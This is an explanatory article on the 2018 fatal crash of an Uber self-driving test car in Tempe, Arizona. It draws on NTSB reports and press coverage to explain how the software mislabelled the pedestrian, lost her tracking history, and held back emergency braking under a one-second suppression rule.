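# Suppressed emergency braking in the 2018 Uber self-driving test car death in Tempe

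## The crash and the system under test

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber was driving itself when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was walking a bicycle across the road. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car, according to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022). An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software registered that a collision was imminent with 1.2 seconds left, but the car did not brake.

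### Mill Avenue, 9:58 p.m.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash for twenty months. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is the fullest account.

Vasquez left Uber's garage at 9:14 p.m. in a 2017 Volvo XC90, an SUV to which Uber had added its own sensors and computers. The car had been driving itself continuously since 9:39, according to the NTSB's *Preliminary Report* of May 2018. It was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop through downtown Tempe, heading north on Mill Avenue in the right lane at about 45 mph (72 km/h). That was both the posted limit and the highest speed Uber allowed the system to drive there.

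Herzberg walked east from the landscaped median on the car's left, pushing her bicycle. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet further along the road, at Curry Road, and four signs on the median directed pedestrians to it. The median also had a large X of red brick that looked like a footpath, which the city replaced with rocks after the crash. To reach the far kerb, she had to cross the beginnings of two left-turn lanes, then two through lanes and a bicycle lane. She had reached the right-hand through lane when the front of the Volvo hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

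The car had been traveling at nearly 45 mph a few seconds before impact. The software was slowing it for a right turn at Curry Road, and little or none of the drop in speed was a response to Herzberg. Vasquez moved the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and pressed the brake 0.7 seconds after it. The car came to rest 189 feet up the road. Vasquez, who was unhurt, called 911. Herzberg died at the scene.

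Investigators who visited the site at the same hour in the following days found it considerably brighter than it looks in the car's dash camera video, in which Herzberg appears only about two seconds before the collision. She was wearing a dark coat, her bicycle had no side reflectors, and the preliminary report placed her on a stretch that the streetlights did not directly illuminate. Five of the six nearby streetlights were working when the police arrived that night. Four nights later, the Tempe police had an officer of similar height and dress stand at the roadside with a bicycle while a colleague drove the same Volvo towards her. The driver could see her from 637 feet away, but was travelling at 5 mph and taking part in a visibility test, so that distance is an upper limit, not an estimate of when an ordinary driver would notice her. Still, the Volvo was only about 350 feet from Herzberg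 when its radar first detected her, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive person in the driver's seat would probably have had time to avoid her or at least reduce the force of the impact. Darkness matters even less to radar and lidar, which send out their own signals.

Herzberg's blood tests showed a high level of methamphetamine, and the NTSB judged that drug use had possibly impaired her perception and judgment. This may help explain why she walked in front of an approaching car. The NTSB also listed her crossing, which broke Arizona law, as a contributing factor. Vasquez and other Uber test drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, so the drug finding has less bearing on the car's response.

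### The people and the companies

Herzberg had lived in Arizona all her life and had been camping on the streets near Tempe. Wired reports that she often carried a radio tuned to the local rock station, collected frog mementos, and had struggled with addiction, details that the official documents leave out.

Vasquez was 44. She had moderated posts for Facebook and run social media for other companies before joining Uber as a test driver in the summer of 2017, and she earned a bonus at the end of that year. BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023) reports that a television show was streaming on her phone during the drive, and that in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

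She worked for Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), the division that built and tested the self-driving system. Uber set it up in Pittsburgh in 2015, after hiring 40 robotics experts away from Carnegie Mellon University, and by the time of the crash it had more than 1,000 staff. Arizona had courted the company, and in 2015 its governor signed an order that let firms test self-driving cars on public roads. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because Uber had refused to apply for a testing permit, and Uber sent the cars to Arizona by truck the next day. The Tempe centre grew to 40 cars and 254 test drivers. ATG's fleet had driven about 50,000 laps of the loop on which Herzberg died. Uber later sold ATG to Aurora, a self-driving start-up.

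The NTSB determines what probably caused an accident and recommends changes. It has no power to punish anyone. Its reports use "probable cause" as a technical term and do not assign fault or legal liability, and federal law bars their use as evidence in civil suits for damages over the accident. The Board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the Tempe crash. The contributing factors it listed included ATG's inadequate assessment of safety risks and its ineffective oversight of its drivers.

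### How the car drove itself

Uber's automated driving system, or ADS, was the hardware and software that steered, accelerated and braked the Volvo. It could run only on routes ATG had already mapped. To make a map, staff drove the route manually while the sensors recorded lane markings, kerbs, traffic signals, road signs and buildings. The stored route gave the ADS its first plan of where to go, and the rest of its work was adjusting that plan to whatever else was on the road. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a 16-page technical paper from the investigation, gives the plainest description of this process.

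The ADS first sensed its surroundings with lidar, radar and cameras. A single lidar unit on the roof sent out pulses of laser light in all directions and measured distance by timing their return. Its range was a little over 100 metres, or about five seconds of driving at 45 mph. Eight radars measured distance with radio waves. Their long-range beam reached up to 180 metres, but only within a 20-degree field of view. Cameras around the car supplied images, which the ADS also needed for reading traffic lights.

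The software then classified each object the sensors had detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist, or "other" if it could not identify the object. Based on this label, it assigned the object a goal, meaning what an object of that kind would normally be expected to do. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would generally have the goal of continuing in that lane. The software combined the goal with the object's tracking history, a record of its past locations, to predict several paths the object might take.

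The last step was motion planning. If one of the predicted paths crossed the car's own, the ADS changed its plan, usually by slowing a little or shifting course. For example, if a cyclist is riding along the edge of the road ahead, the sensors detect an object, the software labels it a bicycle and predicts that it will keep going straight, and the car moves over or slows down. These steps repeat continuously as new measurements arrive. Each step depends on the one before, so if the software mistakes the cyclist for something else, it may predict the wrong path, and the planner may not slow the car even if the sensors are working well.

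ATG put a person in the driver's seat because it knew that its system was unfinished. The NTSB calls this person the "vehicle operator", but the more common name is safety driver. While the ADS was on, the safety driver had to watch the road and the system's behaviour, and take control in an emergency. ATG required its drivers to keep their hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal. Any steering, braking or acceleration by the driver switched the ADS off at once, as did a red knob on the centre console. Safety drivers also tapped a tablet on the dashboard to note unusual events for engineers to review later.

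Training for the job took three weeks and included a closed course where motorised dummies stood in for pedestrians. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* lists jaywalkers among the hazards that trainees practised for. ATG therefore expected its human drivers to deal with people crossing in the middle of a block, but the NTSB found that the software's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

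### Braking, jerk and two kinds of error

Four terms come up constantly in the investigation. Two of them describe how a car slows down.

Deceleration is the rate at which a car loses speed. Engineers give it in metres per second squared (m/s²) or as a fraction of *g*, the acceleration of a falling object (about 9.8 m/s²). A driver who slows by 5 mph every second for a red light well ahead is braking at a little under a quarter of a *g*. Stamping on the brake pedal on a dry road can produce roughly four times that deceleration.

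Jerk is the rate at which deceleration changes, in metres per second cubed (m/s³). Passengers feel it as a lurch. A sudden press of the brake pedal spills coffee that might stay in the cup if the driver built up to the same braking force gradually. If an engineer caps jerk at 5 m/s³, a car that starts with no braking needs one second to reach 5 m/s², or about half a *g*. A limit on jerk therefore delays strong braking, which matters a great deal when a collision is about a second away.

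The other two terms describe mistakes. A false alarm, or false positive, occurs when a system detects a hazard that is not there. For example, a smoke detector may go off over burnt toast, or a car may brake violently for a drifting plastic bag. A missed hazard, or false negative, occurs when a system fails to respond to a hazard that is there, such as a smoke detector staying silent during a fire. Herzberg's death counts as a missed hazard even though the sensors detected her, because the definition depends on the response. ATG told investigators that it had held back the car's emergency braking because it was worried about false alarms.

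### The official documents

The NTSB's four-page preliminary report, published in May 2018, put the first detection at about 6 seconds before impact and the recognition of an emergency at 1.3 seconds. It defined emergency braking in Uber's system as anything above 6.5 m/s². The final report changed these figures to 5.6 seconds, 1.2 seconds and 7 m/s², and added a limit on jerk. The final figures supersede the preliminary ones, which appear in articles from 2018.

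In early November 2019 the agency opened its public docket, the file of working papers behind the investigation. The docket runs to more than 400 pages, according to Fortune (2019), and contains the reports on the automation and on ATG's operations. The Board adopted its final report at a meeting on 19 November, ending its first investigation of a fatal crash involving a self-driving test vehicle. Opening the meeting, the chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that the actions of both the driving system and the safety driver were symptoms of "a deeper problem", which he identified as an ineffective safety culture (IndustryWeek, *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB*, 2019).

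Much of the evidence came from the company under investigation. ATG gave the NTSB the data that the ADS had recorded and, on request, a playback of what the sensors had registered, and investigators built their timeline from these. ATG, Volvo and the Arizona transport department were all formal parties to the inquiry, and the group that studied the automation consisted of one NTSB investigator, ATG's chief of staff and a technical adviser from Volvo. This arrangement was practical, since hardly anyone outside ATG could have interpreted the logs, but it left some findings better supported than others. The findings about the car's movements are well supported because Volvo's factory-fitted recorders had captured many of the same measurements, and the two sets matched when investigators compared them. Volvo's recorders could not show how Uber's software had classified Herzberg or how it had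 planned to respond to her, so the timeline depends on ATG's data for both. The NTSB's reports offer only ATG's own explanation of the reason for the braking rule.

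## Why the software saw an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact

In the days after the crash, outsiders could only guess why a car fitted with lidar had hit a person in front of it. IEEE Spectrum's *Video of Uber Self-Driving Car’s Fatal Crash Raises More Questions* listed three possible explanations. The lidar may never have detected Herzberg, or the software may have mistaken her for something harmless, such as a bush, or identified her correctly but misjudged where she was going. Most experts suspected that the software had misclassified her, since a person pushing a bicycle with bags on it makes an unfamiliar shape in lidar data.

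According to ATG's log, the software did mislabel Herzberg, at times as a vehicle and at times as a bicycle. But a self-driving car should also avoid hitting vehicles and bicycles, so the wrong label does not by itself explain the crash. Until 1.2 seconds before impact, the software did not predict that Herzberg would be squarely in the Volvo's path, so it had no reason to brake for her.

### The car detected her at 350 feet

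The belief that the car did not see Herzberg has persisted. *Enabling Pedestrian Safety using Computer Vision Techniques*, a May 2018 paper, called it "still unknown" why Uber's systems could not detect her.

Eighteen months later, after the NTSB had published its evidence, Fink (2019) repeated the claim in the headline *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Couldn't Detect People Outside of Crosswalks*. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes an account in which the AI failed "by not recognising the pedestrian". That is true if "recognising" means applying the right label, but many readers will take it to mean that the car did not detect her at all.

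The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, at about 350 feet, and the lidar followed 0.4 seconds later. By then the car was roughly 325 feet away, about the limit of the lidar's stated range, so the lidar detected her almost as soon as it could have. The system reported no sensor faults during the trip and tracked her until the collision. The cameras probably helped less. She becomes visible in the system's forward camera recording only about two seconds before impact, and according to the log, every label after the first came from the lidar, so the software may have had little more than her outline to work with.

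### From a label to a predicted path

The software labelled each object using data from radar, lidar and cameras. The label determined the goal the software assigned to the object, which it used to predict the object's path. In choosing a label, the software prioritised some sensors over others and recent observations over older ones.

Whenever an object's label changed, the software kept the object on the car's internal map but stopped using its tracking history to predict its path. The new prediction depended on the goal associated with the new label. For instance, if the software relabelled an object in a traffic lane as a bicycle, it could predict that the bicycle would travel along that lane, regardless of how the object had been moving.

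The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", because it could not infer where an unknown thing was heading. It treated them as stationary and disregarded them unless they were directly in the car's path. This is reasonable for a rubbish bin at the roadside, but it works badly for something that has already walked across a turn lane.

ATG's software also assigned pedestrians no explicit goal unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict from a person's measured velocity that they would cross in the middle of a block, but only while it continuously labelled them a pedestrian.

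Journalists often overstated this gap. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the system could not classify anything as a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk. Fortune wrote, more loosely, that Uber had not programmed the car "to recognize and react to jaywalkers". The mistake is easy to make because one sentence in the NTSB's final report attributes the failure to classify Herzberg as a pedestrian to the lack of a crosswalk. The NTSB's analysis, however, states that the software could identify pedestrians but had no goal of jaywalking to assign to them. This second explanation fits the detailed description of the software much better.

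In June 2018, at the NTSB's request, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists over 24 hours along about 500 feet of this part of Mill Avenue, which had no sidewalks. A nearby concert probably inflated the figures, and the count does not show how many people crossed the road. Still, the NTSB considered midblock crossings a risk that any company testing in a city should anticipate, and it concluded that ATG had not adequately managed the limits of its software.

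### The log, second by second

The table condenses the log in the NTSB's final report. Each label and prediction applies until a later row replaces it. "Left lane" means the through lane to the left of the Volvo's.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary |
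| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the Volvo's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Along the Volvo's lane, fully in its path |
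| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Along the Volvo's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | No new label | No new prediction; Vasquez turns the wheel |

At 5.6 seconds before impact, Herzberg was about 10 feet from the median kerb, where the two left-turn lanes began to form. The radar estimated her speed, but when the lidar detected her, the software treated her as a new object and could not determine her velocity. *Did Uber really botch the switch to one driver*, a May 2018 blog post based on the preliminary report, had asked whether the software matched the radar's target to the lidar's. The entry at 5.2 seconds suggests that it did not, at least at first.

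The software changed Herzberg's label to "vehicle" 4.2 seconds before impact. Once that label had lasted 0.3 seconds, the software had a little tracking history to combine with a vehicle's usual goal, and it predicted that she would travel along the left lane. For the next second or so, the label switched back and forth between "vehicle" and "other". Each switch erased the history, and the software treated her as stationary again. Each time a label persisted, it went back to predicting that she would travel along the left lane, but neither prediction put her in the Volvo's path.

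The blog post plausibly explains why the Volvo would not have slowed for a car or bicycle in the left lane. The Volvo was in the right lane and about to turn right, while traffic on the left often stops or slows to turn left. But the post also describes oddities in the data that called for caution. The supposed car was moving slowly sideways, unlike a real car, and a careful driver slows down before passing a bicycle on the right.

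At 2.6 seconds before impact, the label changed to "bicycle", and a tenth of a second later the software again predicted travel along the left lane. That prediction held until 1.5 seconds before impact, when the label went back to "other". Herzberg was now partly in the Volvo's lane, so the software could no longer ignore her and planned to steer around her to the right. This plan would have made sense for a stationary object on the left side of the lane, but Herzberg was walking to the right, towards the space the car would have steered into.

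The swerve plan remained valid for two more data points. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software classified her as a bicycle again and placed her fully in the car's path. The car could no longer steer around her, so the software registered an emergency, which triggered the one-second hold on braking. It detected the danger from her position and had never correctly predicted her path. Even at this point, it predicted that she was riding along the Volvo's lane, when she was walking across it.

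The speed falls in the last few rows mainly because the car was due to turn at Curry Road. At 3.6 seconds before impact, the software planned to slow for the turn, and the car began slowing about two seconds later.

Earlier accounts made the software's behaviour look more orderly. Fortune (2018) reported that, according to the preliminary report, the system classified Herzberg as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle, as if its classification were gradually improving. Two weeks earlier, *Uber Reportedly Knows Why Its Self-Driving Tech Didn’t Prevent the Deadly Arizona* (Meyer, 2018) relayed a news report that Uber blamed the software that decides whether to avoid an object. According to the blog post, that report was based on a leak that the system had dismissed her as a false positive. The NTSB's log contains no such decision. The closest entry is the label "other", which had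 much the same effect while she was outside the Volvo's lane.

### How a crossing object can seem not to cross

A computer needs at least two positions and the time between them to calculate an object's speed. Suppose a sensor measures an object's distance from the left kerb every half second and gets 20, 23 and 26 feet. The object is moving right at 6 feet per second. If the car's lane begins at 34 feet, the object will enter it in a little over a second, and the car should start slowing down.

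If the software labels the object a vehicle at 20 feet, "other" at 23 feet and a bicycle at 26 feet, and discards the history at each change, it treats the same three measurements as three different objects, each seen once. One position gives no direction of travel, so nothing appears to be crossing the road.

The NTSB's measurements allow a rough version of this calculation for Herzberg. She was about 10 feet from the median kerb at 5.6 seconds before impact and about 20 feet from it at 3.9 seconds, when she had just entered the left lane. She was therefore walking briskly, at a little under 6 feet per second. The left lane was 13.6 feet wide, so at that pace she would have reached the Volvo's lane about 1.6 seconds before impact. The log first places her partly in that lane at 1.5 seconds. A straight line through the two early positions would have predicted her path well, more than two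 seconds before she stepped in front of the car. *Uber Self-Driving Crash* (2019), a blog post by a Google employee, similarly concluded, without doing the calculation, that if the car had kept its past observations, it would have registered a large object crossing the street on a collision course.

Lost history is only part of the explanation. The software classified Herzberg as a bicycle from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, and in that time she must have moved about 6 feet sideways, nearly half the width of a lane. Even with a second of unbroken history, it predicted that she would continue along the left lane. It most likely gave more weight to the bicycle's assumed goal than to its observed movement. The NTSB notes only that path prediction was complex and drew on many factors that were not logged.

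The Google employee suggested another possible weakness with less confidence: the software may have chosen the most likely label and path for each object and then acted as if both were certain. A car built this way would ignore a 49 per cent chance that someone was about to step into its lane. The log does show a single label and a single prediction at each moment, but the NTSB states that the software generated several possible paths for each object, so the suggestion remains unproven.

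### Whether the label should matter so much

In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a message sent from a Honeywell address to a system safety mailing list, Driscoll (2019) argued that collision avoidance involves only two kinds of object, those a car must not hit and those it can safely hit, such as snow or plastic bags. On this view, it hardly matters whether the software classified Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle or a pedestrian, since the car had to avoid her regardless.

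But a car also has to predict where an object will be by the time the car gets there, and a label helps with this. *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) describes the methods in common use at the time. The usual one extended an object's current motion forward, often with a Kalman filter, a standard technique for estimating position and velocity from noisy measurements. This works less well over longer periods than short ones because it doesn't account for roads, traffic rules or other road users. For example, if a car is approaching a bend, a straight-line forecast takes it off the road. Engineers therefore also matched vehicles to lanes and generated paths along those lanes. This gave reasonable predictions in ordinary cases but poor ones when the software matched a vehicle to the wrong lane, and in Tempe the software matched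 a woman on foot to a lane.

Herzberg was walking in a fairly straight line at a steady pace, so the simpler method of forecasting from current motion alone would have worked better. This supports Driscoll's view that avoiding a collision should not depend on getting the label right. It does not show that cars can do without labels, since the simpler method would fail in other places.

Unstable labels are a common problem in this kind of software. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) tested a system that tracks road users from fixed sensors. The system got 47 of 48 objects right, judged by the label each one carried for most of its time in view. The exception was a cyclist riding straight towards the lidar, whose narrow outline resembled a pedestrian's. Labels could still change as an object came into view and its estimated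 size grew. The paper suggests having the software remember more of each object's history, so that it favours the label that has been most probable over the whole track.

*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) uses the Tempe crash to argue that developers should write requirements for perception software in a form that a computer can check. Its first example requires the software to label a new object within one second and keep that label until the object disappears. A looser version requires the label to be right in at least four frames out of five. The usual tests score each frame separately, so they miss how labels change from one frame to the next. ATG's software would have failed the strict rule 5.2 seconds before impact, when "vehicle" became "other". But the rule as written would pass a system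 that called Herzberg a vehicle from start to finish, because it only checks that the label stays the same.

### What ATG changed, and why it matters for braking

After the crash, ATG made the software's path predictions less dependent on an object's label. By the time ATG resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, the software kept an object's previous locations when its label changed, and generated possible paths from all of those locations and the goals that suited the current label. It could also assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was not at a crosswalk. A wrong or changing label therefore no longer made the software discard evidence that something was moving across the street. ATG reported that a newer version of the software, when run on the crash data, predicted the crossing in time, but that version also contained other changes. The NTSB says ATG had been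 planning various technical changes before the crash, but does not specify whether these were among them.

The prediction failure used up the time in which ordinary braking would have been enough. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the Volvo was about 243 feet from the point of collision and travelling at 44.8 mph. Stopping within that distance takes a steady deceleration of about 2.7 m/s², or slightly more if the brakes build up gradually. This is firm braking, but less than half of the 7 m/s² at which ATG's software classed a situation as an emergency. Had the software predicted at that point that Herzberg would cross, the car could have stopped without the emergency rule applying. By 1.2 seconds, only braking beyond ATG's limits could have prevented the collision.

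The erased history may also have made a real emergency look like a false alarm. As the May 2018 blog post noted, the software had suddenly placed a bicycle directly in front of the car, with nothing to connect it to the "vehicle" it had been tracking in the next lane. Phantom detections also tend to appear at close range with no history, and ATG had designed its one-second delay to guard against them.

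## The rule that delayed and then withheld the brakes

Uber's software handled most hazards by gradually changing the Volvo's speed or course. It had a separate procedure for when this would not be enough, such as a car ahead braking suddenly or a pedestrian darting out from behind something. The software began this procedure 1.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and reached the last step with 0.2 seconds left.

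### The four steps

The NTSB described the procedure most clearly in its *Vehicle Automation Report*. When the software predicted a collision, it did the following:

1. Work out what braking would prevent the collision. If this takes no more than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) of deceleration and no more than 5 m/s³ of jerk, brake as needed. If it takes more of either, treat the situation as an emergency and go to step 2.
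2. Hold back braking for one second. Meanwhile, check whether the hazard is real and look for another path. The safety driver may also take over.
3. If the hazard is still there after one second, and braking within the two limits can prevent the collision, brake as hard as necessary up to those limits.
4. If braking within the limits cannot prevent the collision, sound an alert and slow down gradually. Do not brake hard just to reduce the speed of impact.

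The NTSB's term for the one-second hold in step 2 is "action suppression".

A deceleration of 7 m/s² is hard braking, but the Volvo could brake harder. According to the NTSB's final report, the Tempe police calculated that the car could average 0.92 g on that part of Mill Avenue. The ADS could therefore use only about three-quarters of the available braking.

The limit on jerk was more restrictive. A car that increases its braking from zero at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². At 45 mph, it needs about 42 metres to stop this way, compared with 29 metres if it braked at 7 m/s² immediately. By this arithmetic, a stationary object in the car's path counted as an emergency if the software first recognised it less than about 42 metres, or two seconds, away and could not steer around it.

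The software could never use the hard braking in step 3, which came after a short delay, if the hazard was real and stayed where it was. Suppose the car is travelling at 45 mph and the software notices a stationary object 40 metres ahead. Stopping within both limits takes 42 metres, so this is only just an emergency. After a second without braking, the object is 20 metres away. To stop in time, the car would now have to brake at more than 10 m/s² from the first instant, which is slightly beyond what the Volvo could do even on an ideal surface. Braking slightly harder than the limits allowed at the start would have prevented the collision.

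The software could therefore reach step 3 only if the danger eased during the one-second delay. For example, a car ahead might brake hard and then speed up again, or the software might correct a mistaken estimate of an object's position.

Step 4 applied to every collision that the ADS could not prevent within ATG's limits, including some that the Volvo's brakes could have prevented. The Volvo could have braked at a steady 0.8 g on Mill Avenue, but if stopping in time required braking that hard, the software would have treated the crash as unavoidable.

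### The last 1.2 seconds

The hold began 1.2 seconds before impact, because stopping in time would have required braking beyond ATG's limits. The car covered about 60 feet during the next second. The software continued to label Herzberg a bicycle and to predict that she would stay in the Volvo's lane, so its recheck found no sign of a false alarm. The hold still lasted the full second. The NTSB describes its length as fixed and mentions no way for the software to end it early after confirming the hazard.

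The hold ended 0.2 seconds before impact, with the car about 12 feet from Herzberg. Braking within the limits still could not prevent the collision, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Vasquez turned the steering wheel 0.18 seconds later, which switched the ADS off. Because of a slight communication delay in the system, the NTSB could not tell whether the slowdown had started by then.

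The car slowed from 43.2 mph to 39.0 mph over this period, but mainly for its planned right turn. During the hold it decelerated at an average of about 1.2 m/s², one-sixth of ATG's limit. It then slowed noticeably faster, losing another 1.5 mph in the 0.18 seconds before Vasquez turned the wheel. That might mean the gradual slowdown had just begun, but the interval is too short to be sure.

### No alert when the hold began

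ATG's main safeguard in an emergency was the safety driver. The NTSB notes that ATG expected its drivers to step in only if a collision was truly imminent, and not if the software had made a mistake. During the hold, the driver therefore had to make the same judgement as the software in the same second. The ADS gave no alert when the hold began, so a driver who was looking away would not know there was a decision to make.

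The alert came a second later, too late to be useful. Video from the car's inward-facing camera shows Vasquez looking back at the road about one second before impact, roughly 0.8 seconds before the alert.

The ADS could warn its driver earlier in other situations. When the car was about to leave the area ATG had mapped, the system sounded an alert before it began to disengage, and another when disengagement began if the driver had not yet taken over. About 19 minutes before the collision, Vasquez got an alert that the ADS was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. This shows that she responded to the system's alerts, but not how fast she could have reacted in an emergency, since this was not one.

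Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars for Forbes, argued in his May 2018 blog post *Did Uber really botch the switch to one driver and a timeline* that the car should have sounded an alert and briefly jabbed the brakes, which is a very effective way to get a driver's attention. He speculated that the alert was missing because ATG used to put two people in each car. The second person watched the software's output and could shout a warning, and ATG may have removed that person without adding an alarm.

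He repeated the case for an alarm in the comments on a later post, *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth*. An anonymous reader disagreed. The reader thought a hold should last only 100 to 300 milliseconds, too short for anyone to react, and said that in a well-designed system 99 per cent of alarms during that time would be false and would only annoy the driver. The objection is fair for a hold that short, but ATG's lasted a full second, and one of its two purposes was to let the driver take over.

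### The least braking in the worst cases

Up to the limits, the ADS braked harder as the danger increased, but it responded most weakly to the collisions that were hardest to avoid. If avoiding a collision took braking at 3 or 6 m/s², the ADS could brake that hard, as long as there was time to build up the braking gradually. If it took 8 m/s², the ADS did not brake for the hazard at all for one second, and then it slowed gradually.

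*Uber Self-Driving Crash*, written by a Google employee, criticised both the wait and the rule against braking when the car could not stop in time. He called it "absolutely nuts" that the car did not even brake gently during the wait. He argued that a team whose system needed such a workaround to keep it from behaving erratically was not ready to test on public roads.

The delay is easier to defend than the refusal to brake afterwards. A phantom object, such as a puff of exhaust in the lidar data, may well disappear within a second. A hazard that is still there after another second of measurements is more likely to be real, so the case for braking is stronger. Yet step 4 ruled out hard braking at that point. ATG's worry about false alarms explains the hold, but the final report records no separate reason for the ban on mitigation braking. The anonymous reader guessed that ATG had written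 the two rules at different times and had not considered how they would work together. This is plausible, but the NTSB's reports contain no evidence for it.

ATG would have had to drop both rules for the car to brake hard before it hit Herzberg. Removing only one would have changed very little. Without the delay, the software would have gone straight to step 4 at 1.2 seconds, because it had already calculated that braking within its limits could not prevent the collision. Vasquez would have heard the alert a second earlier, and the car would have begun to slow gradually. If ATG had instead kept the delay and allowed mitigation braking, the car would have braked for only the last 0.2 seconds. With jerk limited to 5 m/s³, that would have slowed it by a fraction of 1 mph.

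### What the preliminary report left out

Most people first learned of the rule from the NTSB's preliminary report of May 2018, which described it more simply. The NTSB wrote that, according to Uber, emergency braking manoeuvres were "not enabled" while the computer was driving, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The report did not mention the one-second delay.

The description was right that braking above the emergency threshold was unavailable, since the ADS never braked harder than 7 m/s². But once the software had recognised an emergency, it first held back all braking for the hazard, even braking below that limit. It then braked up to the limit only if that would prevent the collision. A reader of the description could easily miss this and conclude that Uber had simply capped the car's braking, and that the car would still have braked up to the limit for someone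 in its path.

The two reports also differ on the alert. In the preliminary report, the NTSB wrote that the system "is not designed to alert the operator". The final report describes an alert at the end of the hold, which came 0.2 seconds before impact according to the log. The difference hardly mattered for Vasquez, but it matters for assessing the design, because it shows that ATG had included an alert but placed it after the second in which the driver was supposed to act.

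Fortune added to the confusion in May 2018 by reporting that the car's "automatic braking system was disabled". That description fits Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which switched off whenever the ADS was driving, but Uber's own software still controlled the brakes and used them for ordinary driving. Templeton objected to the word "disabling" for this reason. He argued that ATG had judged that its software could not be trusted to decide when to brake hard, and had left those decisions to the safety driver, as every team does with whatever its car cannot yet do. This is a fair description of ATG's plan, but it makes the rule sound more cautious than it was, because a team can rely on its driver for hard braking and still let the software brake as hard as it is allowed to when the driver does nothing.

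### The "false positive" leak

On 7 May 2018, before the NTSB had published anything, the technology news site The Information reported a different explanation from inside Uber. *Uber reported to have made an error tuning perception system* (Templeton, 2018) quoted the main passage, which said that Uber's software could ignore "false positives", such as a floating plastic bag. Uber executives believed that the software had been set to react less to such objects. One source said that "the tuning went too far, and the car didn't react fast enough". Meyer reported that Uber would not discuss the details while it was cooperating with the NTSB.

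The claim became stronger as other outlets repeated it. Hot Air's *Self-driving Uber involved in fatal crash sensed pedestrian but did not react* (2018) stated that the software had judged Herzberg herself to be a false positive, which the quoted passage does not say.

Templeton doubted the leak from the start, because a woman walking a bicycle is much larger than a plastic bag and moves much more steadily. He found it strange that the preliminary report did not mention the leak, since investigators would be unlikely to omit such an important fact if it were true. After the final report, he concluded that the leak had been misleading.

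Templeton's objection is that the rule "did not reduce false positives, it eliminated brake jabs". A false-positive filter classifies a particular detection as, say, exhaust, blowing rubbish or a radar echo from an overhead sign, and the car then ignores it. The log shows no such classification for Herzberg, and at 1.2 seconds the software correctly detected an obstacle that the car was about to hit. The delay then applied as it would have in any emergency, real or false.

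The anonymous reader replied that the delay was the tuning the source had described. A false positive, by definition, looks real to the software, so the software cannot single it out to ignore. Engineers can instead make the car wait before reacting to a whole class of detections, in the hope that the false ones will disappear. The length of the wait is a setting, and ATG had set it too long. The reader also pointed out that the car responded to Herzberg just as it would have to a false positive, by not braking for a second.

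The log supports Templeton's account of how the software worked. The reader has the better argument about the rule's purpose, because ATG itself gave false alarms as the reason for the delay. The leak may therefore have been a garbled description of the delay, but nobody has confirmed this. The delay explains only the last 1.2 seconds, not the failed predictions before them, and the reader accepted that the delay probably did not cause the crash.

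### How the NTSB judged the rule

The NTSB criticised the delay less than the ban on mitigation braking. It wrote in the final report that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre "may be reasonable from a technical perspective", because a system under development will raise false alarms and miss objects. But it added that such suppression could be seen as limiting the layers of protection and reducing safety, particularly when combined with a decision not to brake to mitigate a crash. In Tempe, each rule blocked the braking that the other would have allowed, which supports the concern about combining them.

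The NTSB's formal finding is harder to follow. It is the fifth of nineteen reproduced in Templeton's *NTSB holds hearing on Uber Fatality* (2019), and it concludes that testing on public roads was riskier because the ADS "precluded braking in emergency situations only when a crash was unavoidable". The NTSB evidently meant that the design ruled out hard braking in one kind of emergency, when the crash was unavoidable, and that this was the dangerous part. A quick reader could take "only" to mean that the design would have been safer if it had ruled out braking in more situations.

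The wording has two other problems. "Unavoidable" means unavoidable within ATG's limits, as in step 4, and the finding does not cover the one-second delay, during which the ADS held back braking whether or not the crash could still be avoided. The Board discussed the delay in its analysis but made no separate finding against it.

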